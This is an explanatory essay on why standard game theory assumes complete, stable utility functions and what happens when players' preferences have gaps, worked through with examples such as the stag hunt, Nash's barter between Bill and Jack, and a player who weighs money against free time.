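# Partial and changing preferences in games, and why standard game theory assumes complete utility functions

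## What does game theory assume about a player's preferences?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the result of one participant's choice depends on what the others choose, such as chess, auctions, elections and wage bargaining. Nearly all the economists, biologists and philosophers who use the theory assume that each participant, or player, can rank every possible result from best to worst, with ties allowed, and that the ranking stays the same during the game. A utility function records this ranking by assigning a number to each result.

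People's preferences can be partial, meaning that they leave some results unranked, and they can change. For example, someone may have no view on whether a job with higher pay is worth the longer hours, and may form one only while talking the offer over. Economists have worked out what happens to the theory when players have partial preferences, and linguists and computer scientists have built models in which players fill the gaps through conversation. Both groups start from the standard definitions and relax one or two.

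### Games and rankings

In their game theory textbook, Osborne and Rubinstein define a normal-form game by its players, the actions open to each player, and each player's preferences over the possible combinations of actions. Each player chooses once, without knowing what the others have chosen. A strategy is a complete plan of action, which here is a single action because each player moves only once. An outcome consists of one strategy for each player. Game theorists predict or recommend the players' choices using a solution concept, which is separate from the definition of the game.

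A standard example is the stag hunt, shown below with numbers from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*. Two hunters have lost sight of each other. Each can keep hunting the stag, which takes two people to catch, or settle for a hare, which one can catch alone. The first number in each cell is for Row, the hunter who picks the row, and the second is for Col.

| | Col hunts stag | Col hunts hare |
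|---|---|---|
| Row hunts stag | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| Row hunts hare | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

The numbers are the players' utilities, or payoffs. They represent each player's preference relation, which is defined first and written ≿. The statement x ≿ y means that the player ranks outcome x at least as high as outcome y. If x ≿ y holds and y ≿ x does not, the player strictly prefers x. If both hold, the player is indifferent. Row ranks the shared stag first, the two outcomes in which Row gets a hare tied for second, and waiting for a stag alone last.

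Osborne and Rubinstein allow only preference relations that are transitive and complete. Transitivity means that if x ≿ y and y ≿ z, then x ≿ z. Row prefers a shared stag to a hare and a hare to nothing, and so prefers the stag to nothing. But rankings can form a cycle when someone uses a different criterion for each comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of someone who compares cars A and B on speed, B and C on safety, and A and C on beauty. The philosopher Larry Temkin thinks such cases count against transitivity, while John Broome replies that the desirability of a fully described car should not depend on which other car it is compared with. This report doesn't need to settle the dispute, since an agent with gaps in their ranking can still be transitive.

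Completeness is the assumption that, for any two outcomes x and y, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them (x ≿ y or y ≿ x). Row's preferences are complete because Row's three ranks include all four outcomes. The assumption seems harmless when the options are similar, as investment portfolios are, but less so in another example from the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, where the choice is between two more people learning to read and two more people living to sixty.

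When the number of outcomes is finite, a preference relation ≿ can be represented by a utility function u, with u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x ≿ y, if and only if the relation is complete and transitive. The numbers in such a function are ordinal, meaning that only their order matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives the example of three bundles of goods with utilities 3, 2 and 1. Replacing these with 7,326, 12.6 and −1,000,000 represents the same preferences, because neither list measures a quantity of anything. Since completeness is necessary, a player with partial preferences has no utility function in this sense, even if only one pair of outcomes is unranked.

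Osborne and Rubinstein also assume that preferences are stable. Their players pursue objectives that come from outside the game, and the model is useful only if a player applies the same preference relation to whatever set of actions is available. A player may learn during a game what others have done or are likely to do, but cannot discover their own preferences.

### Equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategy for each player such that no player can reach a strictly preferred outcome by changing only their own strategy. The stag hunt has two equilibria in which neither hunter randomises. In one, both hunt stag, and a hunter who switched would get a hare instead of a share of the stag. In the other, both hunt hare, and a hunter who switched would get nothing. It is not an equilibrium for Row to hunt stag while Col hunts hare, since Row would do better by hunting hare.

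Nash's *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951) starts from payoff functions, which assign a real number to every combination of strategies, so each player can rank all of them. Osborne and Rubinstein instead define equilibrium in terms of preferences, requiring each player to rank the equilibrium outcome at least as high as every outcome they could reach by deviating. They then paraphrase this as the condition that no player has a deviation they prefer. The two conditions are equivalent if preferences are complete, meaning that a player can compare any two outcomes, because an outcome that is not preferred to the equilibrium must then rank equal to it or lower. If preferences are incomplete, a player may be unable to compare a deviation with the equilibrium outcome. Such a deviation is compatible with the second condition but violates the first.

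Some games have no equilibrium if each player must choose a single action. In Matching Pennies, two people each show heads or tails. One wins a dollar if the coins match and the other wins it if they differ, so someone always wants to switch. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has an equilibrium if players may randomise over their actions, which game theorists call using mixed strategies. In the equilibrium of Matching Pennies, both players toss a fair coin. Players who use mixed strategies must evaluate gambles as well as outcomes.

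### Lotteries and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. Ordinal utilities are not enough for choosing between lotteries, as the stag hunt shows. Suppose Row thinks that Col will hunt the stag with probability q, and chooses by average payoff. With the numbers in the table, hunting the stag gives Row an average of 2q and hunting the hare gives 1, so Row hunts the stag when q is above one half. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another table for the same game, in which Row gets 100 for the shared stag, 99 for a hare and 1 for nothing. The outcomes are ranked in the same order, but the stag now gives an average of 1 + 99q against 99 for the hare, so Row needs to be about 99 per cent sure of Col before hunting it. To settle what Row should do, we need to know how much better the stag is, in some sense of "how much".

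John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded game theory as a mathematical discipline in the 1940s, got that information from preferences over lotteries. The Stanford entry on decision theory illustrates the method with a traveller who would rather holiday in Cardiff than Bangkok, and in Bangkok than Amsterdam. The traveller compares a certain trip to Bangkok with a lottery that yields Cardiff with some probability and Amsterdam otherwise. The probability is varied until the traveller is indifferent between the two. If this happens when the probability of Cardiff is 3/4, and Amsterdam is given utility 0 and Cardiff 1, then Bangkok has utility 3/4, the average utility of the lottery.

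The theorem gives the conditions under which this procedure works for all lotteries at once. Take a finite set of outcomes and every lottery over them, including lotteries whose prizes are further lotteries. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of the utilities of its prizes, each multiplied by its probability:

EU(L) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ)

An agent's preferences satisfy four axioms if and only if there is a function u such that the agent ranks lottery L at least as high as lottery M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M).

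- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if L ≿ M and M ≿ N, then L ≿ N.
- Continuity: if A ≿ B ≿ C, there is some probability p at which the agent is indifferent between B and a lottery giving A with probability p and C otherwise.
- Independence: if A ≿ B, then for any C and any p, the agent ranks a lottery giving A with probability p and C otherwise at least as high as the same lottery with B in place of A.

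Continuity rules out outcomes so bad that a player would not accept any chance of them, however small. Many people would say they wouldn't risk death for ten dollars at any odds, but they would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, and crossing a street carries a small risk of death.

Independence means that whatever two lotteries have in common should not affect the choice between them. A traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok should prefer a coin toss between Cardiff and Amsterdam to a coin toss between Bangkok and Amsterdam. People's actual choices can violate this condition, as in a version of an example by the economist Maurice Allais that uses a hundred tickets. Many people prefer a sure $2,400 to a lottery in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Many of the same people prefer 33 chances in a hundred of $2,500 to 34 chances in a hundred of $2,400.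 The two choices differ only in 66 of the tickets, which pay $2,400 under both options in the first choice and nothing under both options in the second. Someone with both preferences cannot be maximising the expected value of any utility function.

Completeness is now a stronger assumption because it covers lotteries as well as outcomes. The traveller must be able to compare Bangkok with a 70 per cent chance of Cardiff, with a 71 per cent chance, and so on for every other probability. Someone could rank the three cities without hesitation and still be unable to make some of these comparisons.

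The theorem fixes the numbers up to the choice of a zero and a unit. If u represents the agent's preferences over lotteries, so does a·u + b for any b and any positive a. If Amsterdam gets 1 and Cardiff gets 5, Bangkok must get 4. On every such scale, the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff, and that ratio reflects the traveller's attitude to these gambles. Bangkok's number is also four times Amsterdam's on this scale, but that ratio is meaningless because it depends on the choice of zero. The numbers also cannot be compared between people, since two travellers may agree on every lottery even though one loves Cardiff and the other merely dislikes it least.

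One can take utility as basic and derive from it what an agent should prefer, or take preferences as basic and treat utility as a summary of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* leaves this choice open. The choice affects how one interprets a gap in someone's preferences. If utility is only a summary, there is no preference to summarise where the gap occurs, but if utility is basic, the number might exist without the person knowing it.

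### From outcomes to actions

In many games, players care only about the consequences of their actions. Osborne and Rubinstein give the example of firms that set prices but care only about profit. They model such preferences by adding to the game a set of consequences and a function g that links each combination of actions to its consequence. A player then ranks combination a at least as high as combination b exactly when they rank g(a) at least as high as g(b).

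A player's ranking of outcomes often does not give a ranking of the player's own actions, because which action is better can depend on what the other player does. In the Stag Hunt, Row prefers hunting stag to hunting hare if Col hunts stag, and has the opposite preference if Col does not. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the actions can be ranked. Two suspects can each confess or stay silent. Both get three years if both confess and one year if neither does. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets four years. Confessing is better whatever the other suspect does, so each suspect can be said to prefer confessing. But each also prefers the outcome in which both stay silent to the one in which both confess, so an observer would be wrong to infer from the confessions that the suspects liked that outcome best.

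A player who cannot rank some outcomes may therefore still know what to do. The missing ranking leaves them unable to decide when their own action determines which of those outcomes occurs.

### Ana and Ben

Ana is in this situation in the following game. She works either a full day or a half day, and Ben either goes to the market or stays home. Each pair in brackets gives Ana's money and free time, and the number after it is Ben's utility.

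| | Ben goes to the market | Ben stays home |
|---|---|---|
| Ana works a full day | (4, 1); Ben 2 | (2, 0); Ben 1 |
| Ana works a half day | (1, 2); Ben 1 | (1, 3); Ben 2 |

Ben's preferences are complete, with two outcomes tied at the top and two tied at the bottom. Ana ranks one outcome above another only if it has at least as much money and at least as much free time, and more of at least one. The four outcomes make six pairs, and she can rank two of them. She prefers full/market to full/home, which has less money and less free time, and half/home to half/market, which has the same money and less free time. In each of the other four pairs, one outcome has more money and the other has more free time.

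| Pair | What the full day offers by comparison |
|---|---|
| full/market and half/market | 3 more money, 1 less free time |
| full/market and half/home | 3 more money, 2 less free time |
| full/home and half/market | 1 more money, 2 less free time |
| full/home and half/home | 1 more money, 3 less free time |

In every pair of outcomes that Ana doesn't rank, she works a full day in one and a half day in the other. If her own hours are fixed, she knows what she wants Ben to do. But whatever Ben does, she has no preference between working a full day and working a half day.

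### Indifference, incomparability and ignorance

Ben and Ana both lack a strict preference between full/market and half/home. Ben is indifferent, since he gets 2 either way. For Ana the two outcomes are incomparable: she neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. If full/market became slightly better for Ben, he would strictly prefer it, but raising Ana's money there from 4 to 5 would leave the outcomes incomparable for her, because half/home would still give her more free time.

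Now imagine another Ana, who always goes by money and uses free time only to break ties. Her ranking is complete: full/market, full/home, half/home, half/market. But Ben may not know this. The game then has incomplete information, meaning that some player doesn't know part of the game, here another player's preferences. Game theorists usually model such ignorance with types, possible versions of a player that each have a complete utility function. Incomplete preferences, by contrast, are gaps in a player's own ranking. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015) make this distinction in social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one collective ranking. They allow for incomplete preferences either because individuals may be indecisive or because individuals may have complete preferences that others can identify only in part.

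Suppose Ben has learned only that Ana prefers full/market to full/home and half/home to half/market. This is a partial description of her preferences, a set of statements that fixes some of her rankings and leaves others open. It fits both the original Ana and the Ana who goes by money, so Ben can't tell from it which one he faces. The Ana who goes by money could complete the description if Ben asked her one more question, but the original Ana currently has no other rankings to report.

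### Why one utility function cannot record Ana's preferences

Suppose some function u represented Ana's preferences, so that u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when she ranks x at least as high as y. Since u(full/market) and u(half/market) are real numbers, one must be at least as large as the other. This would mean that Ana ranks one of full/market and half/market at least as high as the other, which she does not.

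Treating outcomes Ana can't compare as ties does not help. She can't compare full/market with either half/market or half/home, so all three would need the same number. But she strictly prefers half/home to half/market, so those two need different numbers.

A modeller could choose a utility function that keeps Ana's two strict preferences and make up the missing comparisons. Adding money and free time gives full/market 5, half/home 4, half/market 3 and full/home 2. Counting free time double gives half/home 7, full/market 6, half/market 5 and full/home 2. Both functions keep her strict preferences, but they rank different outcomes first. Each gives a completion of her preferences, which is a complete ranking that keeps every strict preference and fills the gaps. There are six completions without ties and thirteen if ties are allowed, and Ana's preferences give no reason to choose one over another.

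Ana's incomplete preferences can't be represented by a single function, but they can be represented by two. One measures her money and the other her free time, and an outcome ranks at least as high as another exactly when it scores at least as high on both. Economists call such a set of functions a multi-utility representation. It reproduces Ana's two rankings and leaves her four gaps unranked.

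## Why does game theory give every player a complete utility function?

Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed completeness in their 1944 book, although they doubted that people can always rank their options. They granted that it might be more realistic to allow for someone who can neither say which of two alternatives they prefer nor call the two equally desirable. They thought that how often this happens to individuals and organisations was a factual question that deserved further study.

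### Von Neumann and Morgenstern's reasons

They assumed complete utility functions mainly so that they could take one difficulty at a time. They were studying what happens when several people's choices interact, and they defended their treatment of individual preferences as a simplification that let them focus on that problem.

Many economists of the time thought that numerical utility assumed too much, and instead described consumers with indifference curves, which join bundles of goods that a consumer ranks equally. Von Neumann and Morgenstern replied that if a consumer can't compare some bundles, the indifference curves don't exist either, and if the consumer can compare everything, including gambles, numerical utilities follow. This is a good reply to someone who accepts completeness but rejects numerical utility, though it gives no reason to accept completeness in the first place.

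Another objection was that ordinary people have only a hazy sense of their utilities and never measure them. Von Neumann and Morgenstern answered that people are just as hazy about heat and light, which physicists had to measure to make progress. Describing heat turned out to require two numbers, temperature and quantity of heat. Von Neumann and Morgenstern told this history to warn against ruling out numerical utility too early, but it is also a reason not to assume that one number per outcome will be enough.

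A gap in someone's preferences would cause trouble for von Neumann and Morgenstern's measuring procedure. To compare the value of one unit of a good with the value of two, they offer a person a choice between one unit for certain and a gamble that gives two units with probability *a* and nothing otherwise. If the person prefers the certain unit, *a* is too low, and if they prefer the gamble, *a* is too high. If they can't state a preference, von Neumann and Morgenstern take *a* to be the ratio of the two values. But someone might be unable to state a preference at 40 per cent, at 70 per cent and everywhere in between. The procedure then gives a range of ratios. Treating the person as indifferent throughout that range would mean that they don't care whether their chance of winning is 40 or 70 per cent.

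Von Neumann and Morgenstern knew that a mathematical theory without completeness was possible. They wrote that it would lead to a "many-dimensional vector concept of utility", which they found more complicated and less satisfactory, and they did not develop it. The two functions that represent Ana's preferences, one for money and one for free time, are a small example of such a vector. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a parallel theory without the assumption. According to Alon and Lehrer (2012), in *Subjective multi-prior probability*, Aumann considered completeness perhaps the most questionable of all the axioms. It took until 2004 for Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok to characterise fully the incomplete preferences over lotteries that a set of utility functions can represent. By then game theorists had been using single utility functions for sixty years.

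### What a ranking alone can do

A best reply is a strategy that a player ranks at least as high as every alternative, given what the others do. A player with finitely many strategies and a complete and transitive ranking of them always has at least one best reply, because the player can compare two strategies, keep the better one, compare it with the next, and so on through the list. Ana cannot compare her two actions, so neither is a best reply, although neither is worse than the other.

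If there are infinitely many outcomes, as when firms can set any price, completeness and transitivity no longer guarantee a utility function. *Coordinate-free utility theory* (2025) cites a theorem by the economist Gérard Debreu that adds continuity, which roughly means that tiny changes to two outcomes never reverse a strict preference between them. The version of Ana who compares money first and uses free time only to break ties violates continuity if money and time can take any value. She prefers 4 money and 3 free time to 4 money and 1 free time, but adding any amount of money to the second option, however small, reverses her preference. Her ranking is complete, but no real-valued function represents it.

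Finding equilibria in pure strategies, where nobody randomises, also doesn't require complete preferences. A player who considers deviating compares only outcomes that differ only in their own strategy. Biggar and Shames (2025), in *Preference graphs*, use these comparisons to represent a game as a network. Each outcome is a point, and an arrow connects any two outcomes that differ only in one player's strategy and points to the one that player prefers. An outcome that no arrow leaves is a pure Nash equilibrium. In Matching Pennies, the four arrows form a loop, so the game has no pure Nash equilibrium.

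In a game with two actions for each player, only two of a player's six pairs of outcomes get an arrow. With ten actions each, only 450 of the 4,950 pairs matter to a given player. The pure equilibria would be the same even if the player could not compare any of the other 4,500. Both of the pairs that matter to Ana's decision, however, are among her gaps. Biggar and Shames draw an arrow for every pair that matters, with a two-way arrow for ties, so their network as it stands cannot represent Ana's gaps.

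Even without numbers, the arrows are enough to show whether one pure strategy strictly dominates another, meaning that the player does better with it whatever the others do. They can also determine how play develops over time. In fictitious play, each player repeatedly chooses a best reply to what the other has done so far. Biggar and Shames recount that when Lloyd Shapley gave the first example of a game in which this process never settles down, in 1964, he specified only how each player ordered their strategies, not the payoffs.

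Other pure-strategy methods also need only an ordinal ranking, but it has to cover more pairs of outcomes. For zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, von Neumann and Morgenstern's rule is to choose the strategy whose worst result is best. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a game in which Row's payoffs are 1, 3 and 6 for the first strategy, 7, 5 and 5 for the second, and 3, 4 and 10 for the third. The worst results are 1, 5 and 3, so Row should choose the second strategy. This requires comparing the 5 with the 3, which differ in both players' choices, so no arrow joins them. To apply the rule to her own game, Ana would have to compare the worst result of a full day (2 money, no free time) with the worst result of a half day (1 money, 2 free time), which is another gap in her preferences.

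Games in which players take turns can often be solved by backward induction. The theorist works out what the last player would choose at each point where they might move, then what the player before them would choose given that, and so on back to the first move. If there are no chance events and nobody randomises, this requires only each player's ranking of the outcomes. Suppose Ana chooses her hours first and Ben sees them before he decides. Ben will go to the market if she chooses a full day and stay home if she chooses a half day, since he gets 2 instead of 1 each time. Ana is therefore choosing between full/market and half/home, and she can't rank them. If Ben moves first, Ana has no best choice after either of his moves, so he can't work out what to expect.

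Completeness guarantees that every player who has to move has a best choice, but backward induction may still not give a single prediction, because Ben would be just as unsure if Ana were indifferent at the last step. Backward induction also assumes that Ana will rank the outcomes tomorrow, when she has to move, as she ranks them today.

### Mixed strategies and Nash's proof

Mixed strategies require cardinal utilities, in which the sizes of the differences matter. In the stag hunt, suppose Row hunts stag with probability 0.5 and Col with probability 0.8. Hunting stag gives Row an average of 1.6 and hunting hare always gives 1, so Row's expected utility is 0.5 × 1.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.3.

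Nash showed that in an equilibrium every action a player uses with positive probability must be a best reply. A player who randomises must therefore be indifferent between those actions. The stag hunt has two pure equilibria and a mixed one, in which each hunter hunts stag half the time. With the alternative payoffs of 100, 99 and 1, each hunts stag about 99 per cent of the time in the mixed equilibrium, so the ranking alone can't determine it.

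Randomisation doesn't fill the gaps in Ana's preferences. Suppose Ben goes to the market with probability q and Ana judges lotteries by average money and average free time. A full day gives her 2 + 2q money and q free time, and a half day gives her 1 money and 3 − q free time. For every value of q, the full day gives more money and the half day more free time. A modeller who adds money and free time, and treats the sum as Ana's cardinal utility, will find her indifferent when q is 1/2. A modeller who counts free time double will find her indifferent when q is 5/6. The two modellers therefore predict different probabilities of Ben going to the market in the mixed equilibrium, because each has assumed a weight for free time that Ana's own preferences don't include.

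Nash's proof that every finite game has an equilibrium also uses these numbers. He starts with any combination of mixed strategies and calculates how much each player would gain by switching to each of their actions, counting losses as zero. For action a, the gain is

gₐ = max(0, payoff from a − current payoff)

Each player then shifts probability towards the actions with gains:

new probability of a = (old probability of a + gₐ) / (1 + sum of all that player's gains)

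In the example above, Row currently gets 1.3. Switching to stag would give 1.6, a gain of 0.3, and switching to hare would give less than 1.3, so its gain is zero. Row's probability of hunting stag rises from 0.5 to 0.8/1.3, or about 0.62. Col gets 1 from either action against Row's even split, so Col stays at 0.8 for now.

If a combination of strategies is an equilibrium, all gains are zero and nobody moves. Nash also needed the converse, that if nobody moves, the combination is an equilibrium. A player's current payoff is an average over the actions they use, so at least one of those actions has a payoff no higher than the average, and its gain is zero. If the combination is not an equilibrium, some player has another action with a positive gain. The denominator for that player then exceeds 1, which lowers the probability of the zero-gain action, so the player moves.

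The rule applies to every combination of mixed strategies, and the result is always a combination of mixed strategies too. The rule is also continuous, meaning that small changes in the strategies produce small changes in the result. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem implies that any such rule, on a region shaped like the space of mixed strategies, leaves at least one point unchanged, so there is a combination at which nobody moves.

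The proof uses completeness when it subtracts one utility from another. If a player can't compare the lottery from action a with the current one, there is no difference to calculate. However, the proof doesn't depend much on the size of the gains. Multiplying all of Row's utilities by ten would make the gain 3 and move Row to 0.875 instead of 0.62, but the points at which nobody moves would be the same. This suggests that weaker assumptions might be enough, and some existence theorems indeed don't require completeness.

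### The Nash bargaining solution

Nash's account of bargaining relies more heavily on numerical utilities than any other part of the theory. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) considers two people who can cooperate in several ways and asks what each should expect to get. He assumes that both are highly rational and equally skilled at bargaining, that each knows the other's preferences, and that each can "accurately compare his desires for various things". His first formal assumption is completeness over lotteries.

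Let d be what happens if they fail to agree. The Nash bargaining solution is the agreement x, possibly a lottery, that maximises

(u₁(x) − u₁(d)) × (u₂(x) − u₂(d))

Nash derived this formula from conditions that a reasonable agreement should meet. No other agreement should be better for both people. If the situation is symmetrical, they should gain equally. If they would agree on x, they should still agree on x when some of the other possible agreements are removed. The result should not depend on the units used to measure either person's utility, since those are arbitrary.

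The proof uses that last freedom to set the utilities of disagreement to zero and to choose units so that the agreement with the largest product gives each person 1. No available agreement can give a total of more than 2. If one did, a lottery with a small chance of that agreement and otherwise the one at (1, 1) would have a product above 1, the maximum. So all the available agreements fit into a larger, symmetrical set in which no total exceeds 2. In that set, only (1, 1) satisfies both symmetry and the condition that no other agreement is better for both people. Removing the agreements that were not available doesn't change this.

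Nash's example is a barter between Bill and Jack, who have no money. The utilities of several goods add up.

| Good | Owner | Utility to Bill | Utility to Jack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book | Bill | 2 | 4 |
| Whip | Bill | 2 | 2 |
| Ball | Bill | 2 | 1 |
| Bat | Bill | 2 | 2 |
| Box | Bill | 4 | 1 |
| Pen | Jack | 10 | 1 |
| Toy | Jack | 4 | 1 |
| Knife | Jack | 6 | 2 |
| Hat | Jack | 2 | 2 |

In the solution, Bill gives up the book, whip, ball and bat, and gets the pen, toy and knife. Bill gains 20 − 8 = 12 and Jack gains 9 − 4 = 5, so the product of their gains is 60. If Bill kept the ball, he would gain 14 and Jack 4, and the product would be 56.

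Multiplying all of Jack's utilities by ten would multiply both products by ten without changing the solution, so the solution doesn't depend on whether Jack enjoys his goods more than Bill does. But suppose we replace Jack's gains with their square roots. Jack still ranks all the barters in the same order, and is only more reluctant to gamble. The original barter now scores 12 × 2.24, or about 26.8, and the one in which Bill keeps the ball scores 14 × 2 = 28. The solution changes even though neither man's ranking of the barters has. The formula therefore needs a cardinal utility function for each bargainer. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), which extended the theory to threats, Nash wrote that the players' attitudes to the results "must be expressed quantitatively".

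When Ana is one of the bargainers, there is no single product to maximise. Suppose she and Ben can agree on any of their four outcomes, and both get nothing if they disagree. Ana's money multiplied by Ben's utility is largest at full/market, where it is 8. Her free time multiplied by Ben's utility is largest at half/home, where it is 6. The theory can select one of these outcomes only if someone first decides how much money an hour of Ana's time is worth.

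### Does a choice reveal a preference?

The best-known defence of completeness is that people always choose something. If we offer someone x or y, they take one, and we can record the one they take as ranked at least as high as the other. This approach, called revealed preference, treats a preference as a pattern in choices, without assuming anything about the chooser's thoughts.

The assumption of a complete utility function fits the way utility theory developed. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a set of lecture notes, describes how economists known as ordinalists argued for giving up numerical utility. The philosopher Frank Ramsey pointed out in 1926 that people's choices under uncertainty contain more information about their utilities than how they rank their options, and von Neumann later rediscovered the idea. Numerical utility became respectable again because it could be tied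 to choices. If preferences consist only of choices, it is hard to see what it would mean for a preference to be missing.

But a person who has to choose may pick an option without having ranked the options. Suppose Ana must choose between 4 units of money with 1 of free time, written (4, 1), and 1 unit of money with 3 of free time, written (1, 3). On Monday she takes the first. On Tuesday the first option has improved to (5, 1), and she takes the second. An observer who infers a preference from each choice will conclude that she ranks (4, 1) at least as high as (1, 3), and (1, 3) at least as high as (5, 1). By transitivity, she ranks (4, 1) at least as high as (5, 1). That can't be right, because she always wants more money if her free time is the same.

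The most natural explanation seems to be that Ana had no preference on either day and took something because she had to. The observer could instead say that her preferences changed overnight, but the theory assumes that they don't change. The observer could also call one of the choices a mistake, but Ana would not agree that she had made one. So defining preference as choice makes preferences complete, but people who pick without a preference will then appear intransitive or fickle. Money-pump arguments try to show that someone with gaps in their preferences can lose out through a series of such picks. These arguments bear on whether Ana ought to have a ranking, not on whether her choices reveal one.

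Games add a further difficulty, because Ana controls only her own hours and so can't choose between full/market and half/home. If she works a full day, an observer can't conclude anything about her ranking of outcomes without knowing what she expected Ben to do. Most of the comparisons in a player's utility function are between outcomes the player can't choose between in the game, so they would have to come from hypothetical choices outside it.

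Game Theory 101's *The Completeness Axiom*, a short teaching page, defends the assumption more modestly. It points out that completeness excludes only a refusal to answer, and that the assumption is reasonable when the stakes are high, though people may give unstable answers about trivial outcomes. High stakes give people a reason to think harder, but thinking harder doesn't always produce an answer, and some of the comparisons people find hardest, such as literacy against length of life, have the highest stakes.

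### Convenience and its price

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's own defence, that the assumption makes the problem manageable, is easier to accept. If every outcome has a number, theorists can take maxima, averages, differences and products, all of which are used in the theory of mixed strategies and bargaining. Whether the assumption is harmless depends on the game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a suspect who prefers the outcome of confessing, whatever the other suspect does, would still confess however a modeller filled in the comparisons on which he had no view.

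In Ana's game, the prediction depends on how the modeller fills the gaps in Ana's preferences, even though the completeness assumption was supposed to set aside a side issue. If money comes first, she always works a full day and the only equilibrium is full/market. If free time comes first, the only equilibrium is half/home. If the modeller adds the two, with or without counting free time double, both outcomes are equilibria.

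### Payoffs as the modeller's summary

Some theorists would reply that a utility function is the modeller's summary of everything that matters to the player, and that payoffs were never meant to describe anything in the player's mind. For them, writing down the function is part of specifying the game, so if Ana's preferences have gaps, the modeller hasn't finished specifying it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also allows for a wide range of concerns, including money, winning and even feeling guilty.

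This works well where something outside the game supplies the ranking. Von Neumann and Morgenstern remarked that all their worries about measuring utility become pointless for an entrepreneur who can calculate costs and profits in money. But no amount of questioning would give the modeller a complete ranking for Ana. The modeller would have to invent the rest, and the player in the game would then have preferences that Ana doesn't have.

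Taking payoffs as given is also awkward when they depend on the thing the theorist wants to explain. In *Game Theory: What It Reveals About What Is Wrong With Mainstream Economics*, Hargreaves Heap (2017) notes that two people may feel differently about splitting a cake equally if they baked it together than if one baked it and the other stole it. A modeller can handle this by making the cake's history part of the outcome. This is harder with institutions. Economists often explain why people organise an exchange through a market or within a firm by asking which arrangement best satisfies their preferences, which assumes those preferences are the same under both. Hargreaves Heap cites experiments in which people care more about others outside markets than in them. If so, people choosing between the arrangements are partly choosing their preferences, and they have no fixed utility function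 to base that choice on.

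## Do people rank every outcome, and does rationality require it?

Aumann criticised completeness in 1962 both as a description of people and as a standard for them. He thought several axioms of utility theory describe real life inaccurately, but completeness was the one he found "hard to accept even from a normative viewpoint" (quoted in Karni and Vierø, *Comparative Incompleteness*, 2020). People whose choices in Allais's example violate independence may want to correct them on reflection, but someone who can't say which of two outcomes they prefer has no obvious mistake to correct.

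Karni and Vierø give the example of a patient choosing between two treatments, one offering 20 more years of life at 70 per cent quality and the other 15 more years at 90 per cent. Multiplying years by quality, as health economists often do, gives 14 and 13.5, which ranks the first treatment higher. But a patient who doesn't already weigh length of life against quality in that way has no reason to accept that ranking as their own preference.

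### The small-improvement argument

A defender of completeness can say that the patient is indifferent. The small-improvement argument, which the philosophers Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang made prominent, tests this by making one option slightly better or worse. Bales, Cohen and Handfield give an example in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, where someone can't decide between bowling and a picnic, and then the tram fare to the picnic goes up by ten cents.

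1. The person prefers neither bowling to the cheap picnic nor the cheap picnic to bowling.
2. The person prefers the cheap picnic to the dear one.
3. The person does not prefer bowling to the dear picnic, because ten cents isn't enough to decide the matter.
4. If the person were indifferent between bowling and the cheap picnic, they would prefer bowling to the dear picnic, by transitivity.
5. So the person is not indifferent between bowling and the cheap picnic. Since they have no strict preference either, the two are incomparable for them.

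The same thing can happen when the stakes are high. In another of their examples, you can save your mother from a flood or your father from an avalanche, but not both. The government offers free grief counselling only to relatives of flood victims. You would rather have the counselling than not, but the offer doesn't make you prefer to save your father.

A large enough improvement usually settles the choice. Lederman (2023), in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, describes Mira, who collects marbles and matchsticks and can't decide whether to trade two marbles for four matchsticks. She still can't decide if the offer rises to five. But she would happily trade one matchstick for a hundred marbles, so her preferences have gaps only where the trade is fairly close.

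One objection to the argument is that indifference may not be transitive. People may treat two options as tied whenever their values differ by less than some threshold. Bowling could then lie between the two picnics in value and tie with each, even though the person notices the difference between the picnics. But two noticeable changes in the same direction would then always break the tie, because together they add up to at least twice the threshold. If the person still has no preference after several noticeable fare increases, a threshold can't be the explanation.

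It is harder to rule out that the person has a ranking but doesn't know it, because someone who is unsure how much they would enjoy bowling will also ignore an extra ten cents. Lederman thinks that in at least some cases there is no hidden preference for further thought or psychoanalysis to uncover. That may well be right, but the small-improvement argument doesn't show it.

Chang thinks the options in such cases can still be comparable, because they can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Bales and colleagues treat parity and incomparability alike. This seems reasonable for utility functions, since one real number can only be greater than, less than or equal to another.

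Bales and colleagues also argue that people cannot have complete preferences, because their minds are finite and there are infinitely many possible outcomes to rank. This argument is weaker, because one simple rule, such as always preferring more money, can rank infinitely many sums. The difficulty is finding a rule that covers money, free time and everything else a person cares about.

### Experiments that let people avoid choosing

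A forced choice can hide a gap in a subject's preferences, so experimenters have let subjects postpone choosing, say they don't know, or leave the decision to chance.

In *Are preferences complete?*, Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) let subjects postpone a choice between a lottery and a sum of money. A subject could commit at once to a slightly improved lottery or a slightly improved sum, or wait a week and then choose between the unimproved versions. Someone who was indifferent between the original options would take one of the improved ones, so this is a small-improvement test with money at stake. Danan and Ziegelmeyer concluded that preferences are "significantly incomplete". But a subject might wait because they expect to know better in a week which option they prefer.

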